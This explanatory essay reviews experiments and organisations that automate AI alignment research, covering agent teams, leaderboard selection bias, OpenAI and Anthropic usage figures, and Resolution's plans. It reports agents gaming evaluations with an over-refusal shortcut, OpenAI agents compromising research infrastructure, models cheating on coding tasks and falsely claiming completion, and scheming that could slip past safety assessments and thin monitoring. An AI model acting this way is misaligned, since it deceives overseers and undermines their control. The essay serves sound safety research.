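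During development, Wen and colleagues also tried something closer to an assembly line, in which agents followed a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse and repeat. This worked less well than giving them no workflow at all. If an idea depended on an untested hypothesis, an agent following the sequence still had to plan and run a full experiment, whereas an agent without a set workflow would first run a small test of the hypothesis. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern across many development runs but did not confirm it at full scale. Still, it counts against the assembly line as a model for research, because the right next step depended on the idea and on what the agent had just learned.

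The August design had more division of labour. Four "librarian" agents surveyed the literature before the researchers started. One monitor read each method's code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the agent's written description. The researchers followed a set loop that required them to write a short paper about each method before training it. Chen and colleagues did not compare this loop with a freer arrangement, so it may have slowed the search. They used it because the papers let people understand what an agent had tried, and writing them in advance stopped the agent from inventing a rationale once it knew the result. Apart from the librarians, the specialists only checked work, and a single agent still took each idea from start to finish.

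Neither experiment tested the AI project leads that the essay proposes. People contributed mostly before the agents started, by choosing the problem, the models and the score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting. A human in charge of such a team would spend more time designing evaluations, and less time answering project leads, than the essay suggests.

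### Broad directions and specific ideas

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine April agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to examine the model's internals or reweighting the training examples. This was meant to stop them from all trying the same thing. A second team of nine got no directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team's best PGR was still almost triple the human baseline, but the directed team improved faster and finished higher. The result supports having a director hand out different assignments, although the experiment compared only one team of each kind.

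In August, Chen and colleagues found that more specific guidance made no difference. The 30 runs they started from a human researcher's idea scored about the same as the 30 they started without one. On jailbreaks, they also ran seven teams of five agents, giving each agent in a team a different human idea. These teams began with a wider range of methods but lost that advantage within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs, the methods were about as varied as if 92 per cent belonged to one family and the rest to another.

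The two results are compatible. A vague direction steers an agent away from what other agents are working on but lets it look for a version that works. A specific idea gives an agent one method that may not work, and the August agents could drop theirs once something else did better. Wen and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they had Claude write many specific ideas in advance. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work.

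The August agents also needed less help getting started. They had a survey of the literature, which gave even the unguided teams reasonable ideas to start from, and a leaderboard, which encouraged everyone to build on the leading method. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used one published technique. Such agreement may do little harm when a problem has a known remedy, and scores kept rising as variety declined slightly. But the agents made most of their progress early, reaching about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Early agreement might do more harm on a problem without a published remedy.

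Sharing findings appeared to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. In runs without internet access, removing the literature survey lowered the best score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. But they ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these gaps. Cutting off the internet while keeping the survey seemed to raise the score from 23.3 to 29.4 per cent, which is probably noise as well.

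How agents share findings may also matter. In the April development runs, copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than having agents query a remote database, because the agents came across results they would not have known to search for. This fits the essay's advice to keep documentation in one place. But agents that read the same results are more likely to pursue the same idea, so the team makes fewer independent attempts.

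### Picking the winner

The August costs support Goldhaber and Hoogland's view that a fleet can afford to fail most of the time. An agent's model usage cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding GPUs, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Anthropic suggests that generating enough ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, but measurement errors make it harder to pick out the best idea as the number of attempts grows.

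Suppose that 150 methods all have a true score of 50, and that random error in the measured scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest measured score will, on average, be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true one, which puts it at about 58, and the extra 8 points will vanish when someone tests that method again. With a thousand methods, the excess rises only to about 3.2 standard deviations, so a larger fleet does not make the problem much worse. If some methods really are far better than others, the top scorer will probably be one of them, though its score will still be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own figures, each of which is the best of roughly 150.

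Chen and colleagues' audits suggest that much of a search can go into choosing between methods that perform almost equally well. On deception, Petri gave the untrained model 7.5 out of 10, with lower scores being safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so both improved on the untrained model, but the audit detected no advantage for the winner over the middling method. On prompt injection the winner did slightly better than the middling method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each fault, and they present the pattern as an open question.

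Rerunning the same benchmark removes luck but doesn't correct a flaw in the benchmark. Akhbari calls the broader problem an "overfitting tax": the more attempts a search ranks, the more likely it is that the top score overstates that attempt's quality. In one of Chen and colleagues' larger runs, for example, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points, but its model refused too many harmless requests, and the eventual winner had 22. The researchers had expected agents to find that shortcut and had set a limit on refusals in advance. That limit accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. In April, by contrast, the authors had foreseen none of the agents' tricks.

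## Organisations built around automated research

Anthropic's teams of agents worked for a few days at a time on problems that came with a score. OpenAI and Anthropic also use agents in their everyday research, where people have to decide what is worth doing. In September 2026 both companies published figures on how much they use agents this way. By then Hoogland had helped found a nonprofit that intends to build alignment research around automation.

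### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, and OpenAI did the measuring itself, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

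By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday worked by people in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The ratio measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug. It therefore doesn't show that the agents did the work of three additional researchers, though Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. A single agent running around the clock contributes three workdays a day, so OpenAI's average equals about one such agent per person, far fewer than the thousands that Goldhaber and Hoogland imagined.

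Use varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Some people there may already be running small fleets.

OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company had much more computing power than in 2025. It doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and hold back the rest.

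Several teams at the company used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is a small example of an institution adapting to agents, apparently without anyone planning it.

OpenAI has had to make larger changes to contain its agents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it found preliminary evidence that one model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure environments. The following week, Astra-class models received 59 per cent less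 computing power in the training OpenAI analysed, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models. These restrictions are the equivalent of a trading firm's risk management, and they already affect which experiments OpenAI's researchers can run.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, proposed that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

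IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26 per cent of the work, which means that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. This is the level just below full autonomy, which none of the work reached. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work.

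In this estimate, Claude was therefore rating itself. Epoch found in tests that models prefer their own output to better human work, so Claude may have been generous. But that would not explain the rise since February if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes an 11-week external assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic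 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led took people no time, and nothing else got faster, staff could do about 35 per cent more (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Doubling the pace would also require large gains in the other 74 per cent, where people still do much of the work with Claude's help. This calculation is only suggestive, because the share of work that AI leads is different from the pace at which models improve. But it is consistent with the company's researchers working alongside agents more often than they hand work over to them.

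### Have researchers become directors?

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, especially in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

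Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar split in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The study covered users in general rather than researchers at AI companies, but the pattern supports Africa's view that good direction becomes more valuable when execution takes little effort.

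Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that can delegate hours of work to other agents, so something like the essay's AI project leads already exists. But at OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, which is closer to supervising an intern than to directing an institute.

Even supervisors see very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. The systems check for dangerous behaviour, not bad research, which is harder to flag automatically.

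### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026, people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, founded a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders include Hoogland, former Timaeus head of research Murfet, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley.

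Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution's founders want better grounds for confidence that it will be aligned. They think AI companies mostly react to faults and use methods that work but give no indication of when they will fail. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in tests to behave well where nobody can easily test it. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if a training method gets enough time and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove it for neural networks.

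The founders say this requires one large organisation because automation needs more engineering than small nonprofits can afford. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Researchers in one building can also exchange ideas constantly. If separate groups compare notes every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six chances to learn from one another.

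Resolution's other argument for being large is that it will need a great many tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. Going by OpenAI's figures, sixty researchers who each used $600 of tokens a day for 250 days would spend $9 million a year. At $7,000 a day, the rate for OpenAI's heaviest users, they would spend $105 million. The funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Tokens at the higher rate could use up almost the whole base grant in a year, and the money also has to cover salaries, processors for small and medium-sized experiments, and some grants to other groups.

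Some of the plan resembles the essay's advice. Resolution expects its early automation to look like ordinary coding with agents, and much of the work to be mundane, such as writing prompts, building tests, and giving a model tools to check its work against a model from another family. Goldhaber and Hoogland had also told groups to start from existing workflows. However, they expected many groups to experiment separately, while Resolution wants to bring several research programmes into one organisation. The resemblance does not show that the essay shaped Resolution, which has other founders with their own plans.

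Resolution would also have a narrower group of people direct research than the essay would. A handful of human research directors, reporting to Irving, will choose the research, hire the staff and set the culture in their own areas. The founders compare this to giving the most promising professors larger laboratories. They think models have less research taste than the best people, so they want to gather experts, give them many chances to use their judgement, and collect data that could help models learn that judgement.

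This approach may make good directors scarcer elsewhere. The founders acknowledge that they may be competing for the few people experienced enough to start other organisations. They also don't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship, although they say people currently acquire taste through mentorship.

### Theory and experiment as two filters

Resolution's main idea for improving the agents' output is to check it with both theory and experiment. Researchers build a theory to explain some results, then test its predictions in further experiments, so a false idea has to pass two different kinds of test. The founders think "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for judging which directions are promising. They were also encouraged by models' recent progress in mathematics, including the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

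A second check helps much more when it fails for different reasons than the first. In the earlier example of a thousand attempts, about fifty failures got past the first check. A second check that also let through 5 per cent of failures would leave two or three, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If half of the failures that got past the first check also got past the second, twenty-five would remain. The most serious objection to automating alignment research also centres on whether checks fail for different reasons.

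### How honest agents could mislead people

Irving and another Resolution founder, Jacob Pfau, had helped write that objection in May 2026, while both were at the AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a hidden objective, and assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They ask whether people could still release a dangerous model while believing it is safe.

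Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. Researchers combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably get it right even if they can't write down the rule. An example of a hard-to-supervise task is deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one.

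Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, but they usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the decisive test may be deploying the model, and a mistake discovered then could be catastrophic.

Human researchers also make these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think the agents' mistakes will be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make errors that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people can review carefully, and people may eventually be unable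 to understand some of their arguments.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of cases. The tests show that models present failures as successes, but people caught these failures, so the tests don't measure how often models produce errors that reviewers cannot catch.

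### Ten studies with the same flaw

An assessment can also go wrong when every study in it is individually sound. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that a model is scheming. A study always clears a model that isn't scheming, but has a one-in-ten chance of clearing one that is. After one favourable study, the chance of scheming falls to one in eleven (0.1 ÷ 1.1). After ten favourable studies with independent errors, it falls to about one in ten billion.

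Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that they clear a scheming model only when this assumption is wrong. The chance that it is wrong is still one in ten, but if it is, all ten studies fail together. The chance that the model is scheming therefore remains one in eleven, as it was after the first study. Someone who treated the studies as ten independent checks would underestimate this chance by a factor of nearly a billion.

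Real studies would fall somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to know where. Copies of one model share their training, and the developer of fab found that agents that searched the literature settled on the same few papers. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers also share biases. Relying on a few key studies would make the correlations simpler, but somebody would have to judge which studies are key.

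A defender of automation could reply that the field will learn from smaller failures. When OpenAI's agents compromised the company's infrastructure in July, it was able to stop the compromise and repair the damage. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry that methods tested on these models may stop working on systems more capable than people, and that the first serious failure of such a system might leave no chance to try again.

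### Whether theory can supply the missing check

Joe Carlsmith had been more hopeful in 2025. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he distinguished types of research by how people evaluate them. Some work only has to improve a number, including much capabilities research and the work of Anthropic's teams of agents. People evaluate empirical alignment research mostly like ordinary science, by checking whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new, testable predictions. Conceptual alignment research is more like philosophy or futurism, because people have to judge it mainly by thinking about it rather than by experiments or proofs. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record with this kind of research.

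Carlsmith proposed automating the empirical part first and using it to help automate the rest. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, or on whether AI assistance helps people judge difficult work. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies to this step too, because experiments that seem straightforward involve many judgements about what to test and what the result means. But their own suggestions are close to Carlsmith's. They would test oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research the model hasn't seen, so that somebody knows the right answer.

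Resolution cites the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and offers theory as part of its answer. Carlsmith also counts mathematics among the fields that people evaluate well. But checking a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Judging whether a real neural network comes close enough to satisfying those assumptions is another hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Resolution's founders concede that their theories will be simplified and that further experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof.

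Theory could still help if its errors differ from those of the experiments. In the example of the ten studies, an eleventh study that made the same assumption would leave the risk at one in eleven. A theoretical check that was also wrong one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about one in a hundred.

The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming. They also think it would be useful to find strong evidence that alignment is difficult, and they stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that they could speak out about it.
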